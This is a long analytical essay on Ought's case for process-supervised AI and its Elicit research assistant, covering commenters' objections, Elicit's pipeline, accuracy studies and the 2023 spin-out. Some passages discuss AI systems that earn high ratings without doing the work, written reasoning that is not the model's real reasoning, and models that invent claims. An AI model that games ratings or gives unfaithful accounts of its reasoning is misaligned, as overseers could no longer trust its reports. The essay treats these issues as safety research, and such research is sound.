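Ought's evidence was strongest for the first step. Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users in April and, by Ought's count, about 10,000 by August. Users said that it saved them one or two hours a week. A self-interested developer would probably also have wanted to see revenue. Ought agreed that willingness to pay was one of the best signs of value, but it was still experimenting with donations as a source of income. In April, Stuhlmüller had written that a non-profit had no obligation to make a commercially successful product and that Ought would pursue commercial success only as far as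 it furthered aligned reasoning. He still thought a widely adopted product would be the best outcome.

The second step conflicted with ordinary product design. Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (November 2022) explained that short answers save users time and make a product feel magical, while exposing its inner workings makes it more trustworthy. Designers also had to choose between giving quick answers and helping users work through a complex task carefully. If Elicit hid its steps to please users, its success would give outsiders little evidence of the steps' value, unless they also read Ought's posts or code. According to the November post, too many crowd-pleasing features would slow the work of proving out process-based systems, and too much research would show at best that they were "theoretically interesting".

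Stuhlmüller defined the second and third steps more exactly in a 2022 comment on a related proposal. He said that Ought wanted systems whose reasoning was "authentic" and "competitive". Reasoning is authentic if it is readable by people, complete, and actually causes the conclusion. It is competitive if the results are at least as good as those of end-to-end systems. Ought hoped to enforce authenticity by giving each step only a small part of the context. For example, a model that is shown one paragraph and asked whether it mentions a placebo cannot base its answer on an unstated view of the whole paper. With a long chain of thought, the model sees the entire problem, so its written reasons may not be its real ones.

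Competing would also take a lot of engineering. Ought thought that setting up a new workflow had to take almost no effort, with the models' running time as the only real constraint. In practice, each new kind of step needed its own data, reference answers and instructions for contractors. Ought had three ideas for measuring Elicit's effect: seeing whether people could use it to write systematic reviews indistinguishable from experts' reviews, using it to update and replicate research reports such as those by the charity evaluator GiveWell, and running a randomised trial. These could show whether Elicit helped people, but none directly compared it with an outcome-based rival, which is the comparison a developer choosing between the two approaches would need.

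The argument's first premise creates a further difficulty for the third step. Process-based systems should have their greatest advantage on tasks whose results nobody can check, but on those tasks it is hard to show a sceptical developer that one system did better than another. Comparison is simple when results are easy to check, but the rival can then train on those same results. Literature review fell between these two kinds of task.

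The last step depended on how quickly AI improved. Ought thought the change to an economy run by AI could take two decades or five, which seemed to leave plenty of time for its plans for Elicit. It planned for Elicit to be the best literature review assistant in 2022, to automate many kinds of research work in 2023, to let users build their own workflows in 2024, and, from 2025, to transform any task involving evidence, arguments, plans and decisions.

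The April post also described a second route to success that did not need the fifth step. Ought expected trouble with early advanced AI to make the advantages of process-based systems obvious. People would then probably switch to them for the most important uses, provided somebody had already learned to build good ones. Elicit could therefore lose in the market and still preserve knowledge that others would later want. But this route works only if the trouble comes early enough to serve as a warning and people interpret it as a failure of outcome training.

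### Why maintainers would refuse the gains

Wentworth doubted that hard tasks divide well. Other readers raised problems that would remain even if tasks did divide well. Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the first April post, did not believe in the process attractor. He agreed that an evaluator with a rule about clear roles would keep a system process-based. But he asked why the people maintaining the system would give the evaluator such a rule, when any real deployment would put them under strong pressure to train end to end for the outcome they wanted.

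One reply in the thread was that a system trained for an outcome in one set of conditions, by people who don't understand how it works, may behave badly when conditions change. Maintainers should worry about this even if they ignore catastrophic risks, because they suffer some of the damage themselves. This is a commercial reason for restraint, and it is strongest where failures are expensive and appear quickly. In other cases, a company can test more widely or train on more varied conditions and keep the gains from training on outcomes.

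Under Ought's own plans, pressure to cut costs could push a company in the same direction. In November, Ought described recording the inputs and results of a complex and expensive decomposed process. After 1,000 or 100,000 examples, it could replace the process with a new model trained on those records. This corresponds to the training rounds in Christiano's amplification scheme. The new model would avoid the worst incentives because it would be trained to copy the process's answers, not to maximize user ratings. But users could no longer read the intermediate steps.

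Another commenter worried that people did not yet have the right processes for models to follow, and that fixed procedures could limit a model's creativity. Ought's suggestion that systems could divide up tasks themselves partly answers this, but someone still has to judge the divisions. The system may miss better divisions if people approve only those they already understand, but approving whatever leads to good final answers would mean supervising outcomes again.

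Vendrov thought process-based systems could also win through savings from specialised, reusable modules. In his example of a robotic arm, a company could train one network to turn camera images directly into joint movements, or it could connect a general vision network to a general action network using a common way of representing objects. The second design is likely to be much cheaper, because many products can share the cost of training the general networks. If a custom network costs 10 units per product and the shared pair costs 60 units once, the shared pair is cheaper from the seventh product on. Vendrov limited the argument to cases where training costs more than running the finished networks.

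Unlike Ought's explanation, this one gives maintainers a motive to keep the modules' roles separate even if they don't care about safety. A company that retrains the vision network to suit its own arm may find that the network no longer works with everyone else's action networks, and so lose the savings.

Modularity of this kind would provide less safety than Ought wanted, though, because each module could be a huge network that its makers trained on outcomes and do not understand. Ought placed Eric Drexler's picture of future AI, a collection of services with clearly defined roles, between process and outcomes because each service would itself be outcome-based. Vendrov pointed out that in language processing hardly anyone outside the largest companies trained models from scratch. Elicit already illustrated the economics he described, since it relied on models such as GPT-3. That kind of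 modularity could spread without anyone copying Elicit.

### Whether large modular systems are easier to understand

Vendrov also questioned whether process-based systems remain easier to understand as they grow. He thought he could probably predict the behaviour and failures of a system that had learned to achieve a known outcome in a known environment better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Malicious inputs can make either one fail badly, but he thought developers could probably generate such inputs automatically more easily for the learned system, and so protect it against them. He also thought it plausible that people should spend their limited time for supervision on specifying the outcome better.

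Ought's later description of its own work supports part of this, since it suggests that being able to read every step does not mean understanding the whole. Ought wrote in November that the diagrams of its decomposed reasoning could be very large, circular and unpredictable in shape, with a lot of information at each point. It was looking for engineers who could display them so that a user could see the overall structure and still examine the details. In his comment on authentic reasoning, Stuhlmüller mentioned tools that Ought was building to record each step's inputs and outputs and find where things had gone wrong.

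But knowing what a system learned to optimise is useful only while its behaviour matches that target. Ought was most concerned about cases where it doesn't, such as when a system finds a way to get high ratings without doing the work. A person who expects that system to pursue the intended outcome would predict its behaviour wrongly. Vendrov's advice to specify the outcome better is sensible where people can recognise a good result, such as a working program, but it helps less with a thirty-year forecast. So his objection is strong against using process-based systems everywhere, but weaker against using them for the hard-to-verify tasks Ought began with.

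### Misaligned parts and misaligned wholes

In the August session, Yonatan Cale worried about misaligned models inside the steps. Stuhlmüller argued that small models have less room to hide things, that researchers can examine their inner workings more easily, and that their tasks are better specified. Developers can therefore collect plenty of feedback on the kind of input a part will receive and search more precisely for inputs that make it fail.

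Cale had also asked why, if limited running time or human feedback could make an opaque part safe, the same methods would not work for an entire opaque AI. Stuhlmüller's point about well-specified tasks partly answers this. A rater can give reliable feedback on whether a paragraph mentions a placebo, but less reliable feedback on a national economic plan. The methods may be the same, but they work better on questions a rater can answer. The safety of the parts therefore depends on keeping their tasks small.

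He also worried that a system of well-behaved parts might carry out a request very effectively but in a way its users did not intend. Each part could do its job correctly while none was responsible for noticing a harmful side effect. Cale wondered whether Ought was relying on the fact that Elicit only gave advice. Stuhlmüller said that it was not, and that the distinction played no part in Ought's long-term case because giving advice and taking action would be nearly the same thing for an AGI. The April post proposed having other parts of the system look for errors before they mattered. That could work for side effects that people know to look for, if someone includes the check in the process.

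### Whether a reasoning tool speeds up AI

After the April summary, a reader asked whether Elicit might help less careful or less altruistic groups, and whether it might speed up research on AI capabilities more than research on safety. Stuhlmüller replied that Ought wanted careless people to use Elicit too, because it would help them notice more unintended consequences. Ought would favour more altruistic groups when choosing whom to work with, and would monitor use to prevent abuse. Ought expected two benefits to outweigh the harm from faster capabilities research. Elicit would lead to more and better thinking about catastrophic risks, and it would move the field towards a safer way of building AI. He argued that if Elicit was useful enough to speed up capabilities research a lot, it should also be very useful for safety research.

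That last point is weaker than it sounds. Let U be Elicit's usefulness, and let a, b and c be how much each unit of it contributes to safety thinking, to the shift towards process, and to dangerous capabilities. The net effect is U × (a + b − c). Greater usefulness magnifies this effect, but the effect is good only if a + b is greater than c. The shift towards process also depends on other developers copying Elicit, so it need not grow in proportion to usefulness.

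The little evidence available in 2022 on whether Elicit helped safety research more than capabilities research was not encouraging. In a comment on the plan for Elicit, one forum user reported that the tool was far more useful for general machine learning than for alignment. Much alignment research appears on two forums that Elicit did not seem to cover, and the user had mostly stopped trying to use it for alignment after a few searches found nothing. Stuhlmüller acknowledged that Ought was not yet supporting safety research very well and said that it was working on this. He added that Elicit was unlikely to help capabilities much compared with organisations that were trying to advance them.

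The reader who had raised the question remained a little uneasy. Important decision-makers rarely seem to care enough about large risks, the reader wrote, even fairly predictable ones such as pandemics, so better planning tools might not make them more careful. Ought answered that it would study Elicit's effects and change its plans if Elicit turned out to do more harm than good.

Cale returned to the subject in August, saying that high-quality reasoning was almost the most general ability anyone could aim for and that someone could use it to plan military robots. Stuhlmüller thought misuse was easier to handle than misalignment, because it resembled problems people already faced and because Ought could restrict access. At the end of the exchange, Cale asked whether Ought would reconsider the product if it could not restrict access, and another participant, Lorenzo Buonanno, asked whether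 speeding up technology was good in general.

Another participant worried that Elicit would help people find support for what they already believed. Brady distinguished people who end up with one-sided evidence by accident from those who want it. To help the first group, Elicit looked for papers that reached different conclusions and did not rank papers higher for having more citations. He accepted that Elicit might give the second group a slight advantage for now, but expected other search tools with language models to be just as useful to them in the longer term.

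Ought's replies were based on a belief that better reasoning could change how AI development turned out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued that improving public debate would not stop one careless laboratory from destroying the world a few months later. In a 2022 discussion of that view, Stuhlmüller wrote that he would normally consider it close to impossible to make humanity more competent at policy, development and coordination. He thought it was "only very hard" in this case, because progress towards AGI would also bring better tools for reasoning and planning. If so, the best tools would arrive shortly before the most dangerous systems, leaving people little time to use them.

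## How Elicit was built from supervised steps, and how well the steps worked

By April 2022 Ought had spent about seven months on Elicit's literature-review workflow, which joined about ten subtasks into one program. In an essay for the OECD, Byun and Stuhlmüller explained that the subtasks came from what researchers do when they review literature, which is to search, summarise, classify, sort and extract information. Ought set up models to do these jobs separately and wrote software to pass the results along.

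### From a question to a table of papers

Ought published a description of the workflow as it stood on 25 April 2022. In the table below, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci are four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, from smallest to largest.

| Step | What went in | What came out | What did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find keywords | The user's question | The question without words like "the" and "and" | Ordinary software |
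| Retrieve papers | Keywords and any filters | Titles and abstracts of the top 1,000 results | Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers |
| Rank, first pass | Question, titles, abstracts | A relevance score for each paper | Babbage |
| Rank, second pass | Question, titles, abstracts | The top eight papers | A fine-tuned T5, a smaller language model |
| Summarise | Question and one abstract | One sentence on what the abstract implies | Davinci, fine-tuned on about 2,000 examples |
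| Classify the answer | A yes/no question and the summary | "Yes" or "no" | A fine-tuned Davinci |
| Classify the study | The words used to describe it | Whether it is a randomised controlled trial | A simple word-based classifier |
| Extract numbers | One abstract | Number of participants or of studies | Davinci with written instructions |
| Extract treatments | One abstract | The intervention and the dose | A fine-tuned Curie |
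| Find critiques | Later papers that cite this one | Those most likely to criticise its methods | Ada, then a fine-tuned Curie |

Byun and Stuhlmüller used the example "What is the impact of creatine on cognition?" Elicit would reduce this to something like "impact creatine cognition" and send it to Semantic Scholar. The two ranking models would cut the results to eight papers, each with its own row in a table. Davinci would then read each abstract separately and write a sentence about creatine and cognition. The user could add columns for the dose or the number of participants and click on a row to compare its contents with the abstract.

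The keyword search could leave relevant papers out of the table before any language model had assessed them. For example, it could miss a study that measured memory but never used the word "cognition". Ought planned to fix this by searching 200 million abstracts by meaning. In the August 2022 question session, someone who had tried Elicit in fields they knew reported that it missed studies they expected to see. Elicit also summarised bad studies the same way as good ones.

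An execution engine decided when each step ran. Engineers only had to specify which steps depended on which others, as Ought explained in its plan for Elicit. The engine ran independent steps at the same time and sent results to the screen as they arrived, so titles appeared before summaries. The largest models took more than a second per call, so the 40 calls needed to generate five columns for eight papers would have taken over 40 seconds if run one after another.

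Ought chose the steps, wrote the instructions and fine-tuned some of the models on examples of single tasks, but it had not trained any of the large models from scratch. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 end to end, mostly on text from web pages. In the August session, Ought said the models were barely good enough to stand in for crowd workers, which limited what it could learn from them.

### The one-sentence summaries

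Ought worked on the summarising step in late 2021. It began with few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples in the model's instructions without changing its weights. The resulting sentences were often irrelevant or hard to understand, and some contained hallucinations, meaning claims that the abstract did not support.

Ought described GPT-3 here as "capable but unaligned". The model was given the whole abstract and could have copied the most relevant sentence word for word, but it sometimes made things up. This was a mild case of the problem Cale had raised about misaligned parts, because the model did something other than what Ought wanted even on a small, well-specified task.

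Ought then became one of the first users of OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3. Fine-tuning made the sentences more relevant and easier to understand, but at first it made hallucination worse. Ought did not say why, but one plausible reason is that some of the example summaries went slightly beyond their abstracts, so the model learned to do the same. Ought then fine-tuned the model repeatedly on better and better data, and hallucination fell without the sentences becoming less relevant, which would fit this explanation.

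In a comment on the April plan, Stuhlmüller put the remaining rate of misrepresentation at about 10% and called this "obviously still unacceptable". If one summary in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, all eight summaries on a results page are right only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Ought told users to think of Elicit's output as 80–90% accurate. It also renamed the column of summaries from "Answer to your question" to "Takeaway from abstract", because the old name sounded too strong and didn't make clear where the answer came from.

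Ought could retrain this step without changing the others, as it had argued process-based systems would allow, but it still needed several rounds of work to get one sentence right nine times in ten. Stuhlmüller listed further remedies, including separate models to verify each claim, debate between models, and reinforcement learning from human preferences.

### A viewer for every step

In a longer workflow, a wrong answer could come from any of hundreds of model calls. Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) to help developers find which call caused the error. It released ICE in September 2022 with the post *A Library and Tutorial for Factored Cognition with Language Models*.

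ICE is an open-source Python library that records the function calls in a program as it runs. The developer can view this record, called a trace, in a web browser as an ordered tree of calls. Clicking on a call shows its inputs, output and code. For a call to a language model, this includes the exact prompt, with colours marking the text that the program inserted. A separate table lists all the calls to one function, so the developer can compare, for example, how the same step handled each paragraph of a paper.

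The accompanying tutorial, *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022), builds a small program for answering questions about papers. The program gives GPT-3 one paragraph at a time, with a prompt asking whether the paragraph answers the question "What was the study population?", and records the probability that GPT-3 assigns to "Yes". For a paper on a trial of antibiotics in preschool children, the first paragraph scored about 0.02 and the sixth scored 0.47. The program passes the highest-scoring paragraphs to another model call, which writes the answer. A person can also do any step in place of the model, or edit its suggested answer. In Ought's early experiments, people had done all the steps.

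Ought (2022) said it had found ICE useful in its work on Elicit. An outside developer later adapted the viewer for LangChain, another library for chaining model calls, and released the result as *langchain-visualizer*.

Ought also learned from ICE that reading a long trace from beginning to end is a poor way to check it. In the 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Byun said this amounts to repeating the work, which is inefficient and doesn't scale. She recommended independent checks, such as testing whether the conclusions are logically consistent and how much they change when the inputs change. Reading individual steps is still useful for tracking down a known error, but it is impractical for approving a run with thousands of steps.

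### Finding the placebo in a trial report

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, described how Ought used ICE to improve Elicit's answers about papers. Their method was a loop:

1. Write a program with very few steps.
2. Run it on papers for which people have already written correct answers.
3. Score the program's answers.
4. Open the wrong answers in ICE and find the step that failed.
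5. Split that step into smaller ones, or repair it by changing its instructions, examples or source text.
6. Return to the second step, until the program is good enough or the time or money runs out.

They called this process supervision, meaning that a developer checks the outputs of individual steps to improve the program. The AI laboratories used the same phrase for a way of training a single model.

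One of their tasks was to say whether a randomised controlled trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. A placebo is a dummy treatment that resembles the real one but lacks its active ingredient, so participants don't know which they are getting. A trial with a good placebo usually gives stronger evidence than one that compares a treatment with no treatment.

Elicit's existing method had two steps. A ranking model chose the most relevant paragraph in the paper, and text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, answered from that paragraph. In 71% of 48 trials, the method was right about whether there was a placebo. All 14 errors were on trials that did have one, and each time the ranking model had failed to choose the paragraph that described the placebo most clearly. In a trial of vitamin C for sepsis, for instance, it chose a passage comparing results in the two groups. Another part of the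 paper described the placebo, a solution of dextrose in water.

Reppert and colleagues then considered how they found the answer themselves. Papers usually describe their arms, the groups that receive different treatments, and one arm is often clearly the placebo. Many paragraphs also contain evidence about the placebo. The researchers therefore wrote a program that used both sources of information. The table shows a simplified run on a trial that gave communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo.

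| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare paragraphs two at a time to find the best description of the arms | Paragraph 12 ranks highest |
| Name the arms | Azithromycin and placebo |
| Describe what each arm received | The antibiotic; the same liquid without the antibiotic, in an identical bottle |
| Does either arm look like a placebo? | Yes |
| Could participants tell which arm they were in? | Yes |
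| Verdict from the arms | Unclear |
| Does this paragraph indicate a placebo? (once for every paragraph) | Yes, unclear, and so on |
| Verdict from the paragraphs | Yes |
| Combined verdict | Yes |

Ordinary code combined the verdicts, returning "yes" if one route found a placebo and the other did not contradict it. To describe the placebo, the program ranked the paragraphs again and answered from the highest-ranked ones. It correctly reported that the placebo group had received the liquid used in the azithromycin suspension, in bottles labelled the same way.

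The final answer is right, but one step looks wrong, because participants with identical bottles should not have been able to tell which arm they were in. The traces showed that this happened regularly. Whenever the program identified a placebo arm, it also classified the placebo as one that participants might recognize, and so it returned "unclear". Nearly all the improvement came from the paragraph-by-paragraph route, though someone looking only at the final answers might have credited both routes.

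### Accuracy on three tasks

The second task was to work out how participants moved through a trial. The program had to name the experiments in a paper and the arms of each, and report how well participants in each arm had kept to the treatment (adherence). The third task used questions from QASPER, a public set of questions and expert answers about papers on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Reppert and colleagues measured accuracy on papers they had set aside for testing.

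| Task | Answers tested | Elicit's existing method | Best new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| What were the arms? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How good was adherence? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about NLP papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

These gains are large, but on the yes/no question about placebos, a simple rule the researchers wrote did almost as well without a language model. The rule looked for phrases such as "open-label", which means that participants know what they are getting, and then for words such as "placebo". It reached 94%, two trials behind the elaborate program. It did badly at describing the placebo, with 2 out of 20 correct against the program's 13. Ought had deliberately started with an easy task, and splitting it up helped much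 only on the harder half.

The papers gave information about adherence for only 56 of the 135 arms, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored about 59%. Elicit's existing method scored below that, and the new one scored 11 points above it. The new method missed adherence information in 18 cases, down from 51, but in 12 cases, up from 6, it reported adherence that the paper did not mention.

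For the second and third tasks, the best method kept the old one's two stages, selecting text and then answering from it, but Reppert and colleagues improved each stage. To select paragraphs, they measured how likely GPT-3 was to respond with the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". The score was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens (words or parts of words), exp((1/t) × Σ log p_i), where t is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability of the i-th token given the ones before it. The program kept the paragraphs with low scores. On adherence, the share of relevant paragraphs it found rose from 9% to 76%. To improve the answers, they added examples of questions that an expert had answered from a paper.

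Ought also tried adding more steps. One reread all the selected paragraphs together and discarded any that weren't needed. Another added missing context in square brackets, such as whom "she" referred to, because missing context had misled Ought's judges in the film-review experiments. Both steps helped to identify experiments, but each lowered accuracy on adherence from 61% to 54%. The paper is therefore better evidence that finding and repairing weak steps helps than that dividing tasks more finely does.

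The placebo study came closer to comparing many small steps with one capable worker than Ought's experiments with people did. The researchers put as much of each paper as possible into a single prompt and asked GPT-3 to reason step by step. GPT-3 scored 69% on whether there was a placebo and 30% on what it was, compared with the program's 98% and 65%. But the model could handle only 4,096 tokens at once, including its answer, so the whole paper often did not fit. Reppert and colleagues said that their decompositions helped mostly by making better use of long texts. A model that could process whole papers reliably would remove much of that advantage.

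The researchers also had the correct answer to every test question. They traced bad answers back to bad steps and kept the changes that raised final accuracy. This is a form of selection on outcomes, although a person made each change and could see what every step was supposed to do. The results show that readable steps make a program easier to repair when someone knows the right answers, which no one does for hard-to-verify tasks.

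### Checking summaries claim by claim

By late 2023 Elicit was a separate company, and its staff returned to the problem of unsupported claims. George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, tested a way of splitting up the checking of a summary. A language model lists the summary's claims, and separate calls then estimate the probability that the source supports each one. If the claims are independent, the probability that the whole summary is correct is the product of these estimates:

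P(summary) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim n)

A summary with six claims, each 95% likely to be right, gets a score of about 74%. The program compares this score with a threshold to decide whether to flag the summary.

They first tested the method on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark that includes summaries with subtle errors planted in them. With ChatGPT, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% when the model reasoned through the whole summary before judging it. Asking ChatGPT to list and check the claims in a single prompt gave 63.3%, so most of the gain came from using separate calls. With the stronger GPT-4, the method scored 76.2%, against 75.5% for reasoning through the whole summary, a difference small enough to be chance.

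George and Stuhlmüller then had four models summarise the abstracts of eight papers for each of 200 real Elicit searches. To save money, they checked whole sentences, and only against the abstracts that each sentence cited. For example, a summary might include a sentence stating that a 2010 study by Benton found that creatine improved memory in vegetarians but not in meat eaters. The checker is given only that sentence and Benton's abstract. When it finds an unsupported sentence, it writes a short critique. The model that wrote the summary then receives all the critiques and revises its text.

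The authors checked about 100 of GPT-4's verdicts by hand. They agreed every time GPT-4 judged a claim supported, but only 66% of the time when it judged a claim unsupported. They therefore multiplied the reported counts by two-thirds to estimate the real number of hallucinations.

| Model | Estimated hallucinations per summary | After revision | Summaries with at least one reported | After revision |
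|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 63% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 0.62 | 0.49 | 54% | 42% |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 | 0.95 | 83% | 72% |
| Claude Instant | 1.57 | 1.24 | 87% | 82% |

Many of the errors were subtle. A summary might slightly exaggerate a finding, cite two papers for a claim that only one supported, or present a study's purpose as its result. The authors thought they would probably have missed many of these without GPT-4's critiques.

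Splitting the work made a bigger difference to correction than to detection. When GPT-4 criticised its own summary as a whole and then revised it, the reported count rose from 1.55 to 2.13. With GPT-4's sentence-by-sentence critiques, it fell from 1.55 to 0.51. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 was told to give "VERY harsh" and lengthy feedback in the whole-summary version, which may have encouraged it to find faults that were not there.

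The choice of judge also affected the results. When GPT-4 counted the remaining errors in its own summaries, it found 0.51 per summary after revisions based on its own critiques and 1.19 after revisions based on ChatGPT's. ChatGPT, judging its own summaries, also found fewer errors after using its own critiques (0.66) than after using GPT-4's (0.85). The revisions may partly be tailored to a particular checker. The table's figures for GPT-4 and ChatGPT are averaged over different critics and judges to reduce this effect, so they are more conservative than the best individual results.

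### What each new step cost

Ought needed people to build and test every step, and even small questions were sometimes too hard for cheap labour. For the placebo and adherence tasks, two workers on the data-labelling platform Surge each wrote an answer separately. An Ought employee then reviewed both and wrote the final version, sometimes accepting a worker's answer but more often changing it substantially. Later, when George and Stuhlmüller had non-expert contractors judge claims about papers, the contractors agreed with one another on only 38% of the unsupported ones.

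Writing the instructions also took work. One prompt for extracting adherence was several pages long and was written as a chapter of a fictional textbook. It included four papers as worked examples, then presented the new paper as the next exercise. Reppert and colleagues found that this made the model less likely to make things up, since textbook answers rarely go beyond the text supplied with the exercise. They expected later models to need fewer such tricks.

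Ought also trained small classifiers to find passages about adherence, which raised accuracy at that step from 72% to 94%. To get the training data, it used several weak models to pick out likely passages from thousands of papers and had experts correct the results. Scoring paragraphs with GPT-3 worked about as well and needed almost no new data, but it left more of the judgement to a large model that OpenAI had trained and nobody at Ought could inspect.

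Ought hoped to automate most of this labour. It imagined typing "categorize whether this study is a randomized controlled trial" and having a system of models and contractors plan the task, criticise the plan and carry it out. Reppert and colleagues expected language models to take over writing the decompositions, diagnosing errors and fixing them. They thought process supervision was ahead at the start of 2023 because models were still too weak to do complex tasks in one call. They expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise" if process supervision lacked infrastructure that could scale.

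## The 2023 spin-out of Elicit and the bet restated for a company

Ought relied almost entirely on donations, which totaled about $14.6 million between March 2017 and February 2024, according to tax figures in ProPublica's *Ought Inc*. Open Philanthropy's grants grew from $525,000 in 2018 to $1 million in 2019 and $1,593,333 in 2020, according to its *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020). Other supporters included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. In April 2022 Ought told Elicit's users that its funders and staff mainly wanted AI to go well for the world.

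Open Philanthropy made its first grant to Ought because it considered the topic important and neglected, trusted Christiano's opinion of the plan, and thought Stuhlmüller would adjust if problems appeared. It expected to renew its support if the research impressed its technical advisers, and considered other measures of success less important. Ought did not need customers to meet those terms, and in April 2022 Stuhlmüller said it still had no obligation to succeed commercially.

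That August, Ought was considering only minor sources of income: donations from users and perhaps a paid side product that would let organisations run Elicit on their own documents. Thirteen months later, it sold Elicit to a new company.

The table gives Ought's finances in millions of dollars. The last row comes from Siviq's *Ought Inc*, another compilation of tax data.

| Year ending February | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
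|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 2020 | 4.75 | 1.18 | 3.84 |
| 2021 | 1.78 | 1.17 | 4.43 |
| 2022 | 0.80 | 1.56 | 3.77 |
| 2023 | 5.06 | 3.12 | 5.71 |
| 2024 | 2.16 | 2.41 | 1.96 |
| 2025 | 8.19 | 0.04 | 10.10 |

### The grant from the Future Fund

One grant probably explains the jump in income in the year to February 2023. By July 2022 Ought had received $5 million from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. This was more than Open Philanthropy's three grants combined. FTX collapsed that November. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund's chief executive had resigned and that people at the fund expected many of its grants to go unpaid.

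Ought seems to have had most or all of its money by then. Its tax return for that year, which Siviq reproduces, shows $5,002,325 in donations. Nearly all of its assets were cash and savings, and none were unpaid pledges. The return doesn't name the donors, so the match with the $5 million grant is circumstantial. If the whole grant arrived that year, other donors gave only $2,325 in total, which would be odd for a laboratory with several regular funders, so part of the grant may never have come.

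It is less clear whether Ought kept the money. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, set aside its own FTX grant and later returned it, minus expenses, to the bankruptcy estate, according to ARC's *Funding from FTX*. ARC found the decision easy because it still had most of the grant and had other supporters, but it thought the moral question was more complex for organisations that had already spent theirs. Ought spent $3.12 million in the year it received its grant.

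The following year, Ought's net assets fell by $3.75 million, of which its operating deficit accounts for only $0.25 million. The other $3.5 million could be a repayment to FTX's estate, which recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing them. It could equally be a transfer related to the spin-out or a correction to earlier accounts.

### The terms of September 2023

Ought sold its intellectual property to Elicit in return for an equity stake, and most of its staff moved to the new company. According to Ought's announcement, a board of three decided to sell, and none of its members, Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, had a conflict of interest in the new company. Non-profit lawyers advised them, and they had an independent valuation. The announcement gives neither the price nor the size of the stake.

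These safeguards mattered because the same people had run the seller and would run the buyer. Cotton-Barratt had joined the board only in May 2023, and Evans replaced Stuhlmüller as chief executive in August, according to ProPublica. Ought's return for the year to February 2023 shows that Stuhlmüller was then its sole member, a position something like a sole shareholder's, with the exclusive right to elect directors and to vote on any sale of substantially all its assets. Ought may have changed these rules before the sale. If it did not, the directors, though they had no stake in the buyer, owed their seats to its founder, so the outside valuation was the more important protection for Ought.

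Elicit announced $9 million in seed funding. Fifty Years, a fund that backs scientific and technical companies, led the round. The individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Thomas Ebeling, a former chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Elicit reported over 200,000 monthly users, about twenty times the number Ought counted in August 2022. It also launched a version that could list concepts found across many papers, such as all the effects of creatine. The old version had mostly described papers one at a time.

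### What became of Ought

The board expected Ought to do very little for the next few years. The non-profit might resume work if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors, so Ought's future as a laboratory depended partly on Elicit's commercial success.

The board's forecast was accurate. In the year to February 2025, Ought spent $43,510, about 1.4% of what it had spent two years earlier. Charity Navigator's *Ought Inc*, which uses data from that year's return, still includes a mission statement that describes Ought as "currently building Elicit".

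Ought was also richer than ever. It reported $8.19 million in income that year and ended it with $10.1 million in net assets. The source of the income does not appear in the published figures. Ought might have sold some of its shares in Elicit, or a donor might have made a large gift. A rise in the value of shares Ought still held is less likely, because American non-profits normally report such gains separately from income. Whatever the stake was worth to investors, Ought could not have recorded it at more than $1.96 million in February 2024, because its total assets were $1.96 million.

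If the $10.1 million was mostly cash, it could have paid for about three years of research at Ought's highest rate of spending. Process-based AI lost its only dedicated non-profit laboratory in 2023, and by early 2025 a lack of money may no longer have been the reason it didn't have one.

### What the new legal form required

Delaware law, under which most venture-backed American startups are incorporated, sets out the usual obligations of a public benefit corporation. The company must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company's conduct materially affects. At least every two years, the company must report to shareholders on how it has promoted the benefit.

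The law does not tell directors how much weight to give each interest. It requires no outside audit of the benefit, and the company does not have to publish its report. If the directors of a private company neglect the mission, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue; users and former donors cannot. Shareholders can also vote to give up the status. The form therefore protects directors who sacrifice some profit for the mission, but it does little to stop them from sacrificing the mission for profit. If Elicit follows the Delaware rules and Ought's stake is large enough, Ought is one of the few parties that could sue.

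Elicit gave its mission as scaling up good reasoning with machine learning, starting with researchers. Ought's board described it as making sure that progress in machine learning can help people reach good answers to hard questions. Neither version includes supervising process. Two months before the sale, Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023) had described a $358,000 grant as support for Elicit and for research that made the case for process supervision. If the charter resembles the public wording, Elicit would fulfill its legal purpose even if it helped researchers with one enormous outcome-trained model, but it would then have abandoned Ought's second test of success, which was to teach people about safe designs.

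### Capital, and what it buys

The argument for a company starts with costs. Ought doubled its spending in the year to February 2023, including $1.13 million on information technology, up from at most $0.54 million the year before. Elicit sent its users' questions through models that other companies charged for, so more users meant larger bills. At that year's rate of spending, Ought's reserves would have lasted less than two years. Investors had a reason to cover the running costs of a free tool with 200,000 monthly users, but donors who were paying for research had no obvious reason to do so.

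The bet itself was also a reason for the spin-out. A product that survives on grants cannot show other developers that its approach makes commercial sense, however good it is. Once Elicit had to support itself through revenue, its results would matter even to a developer who cared only about money.

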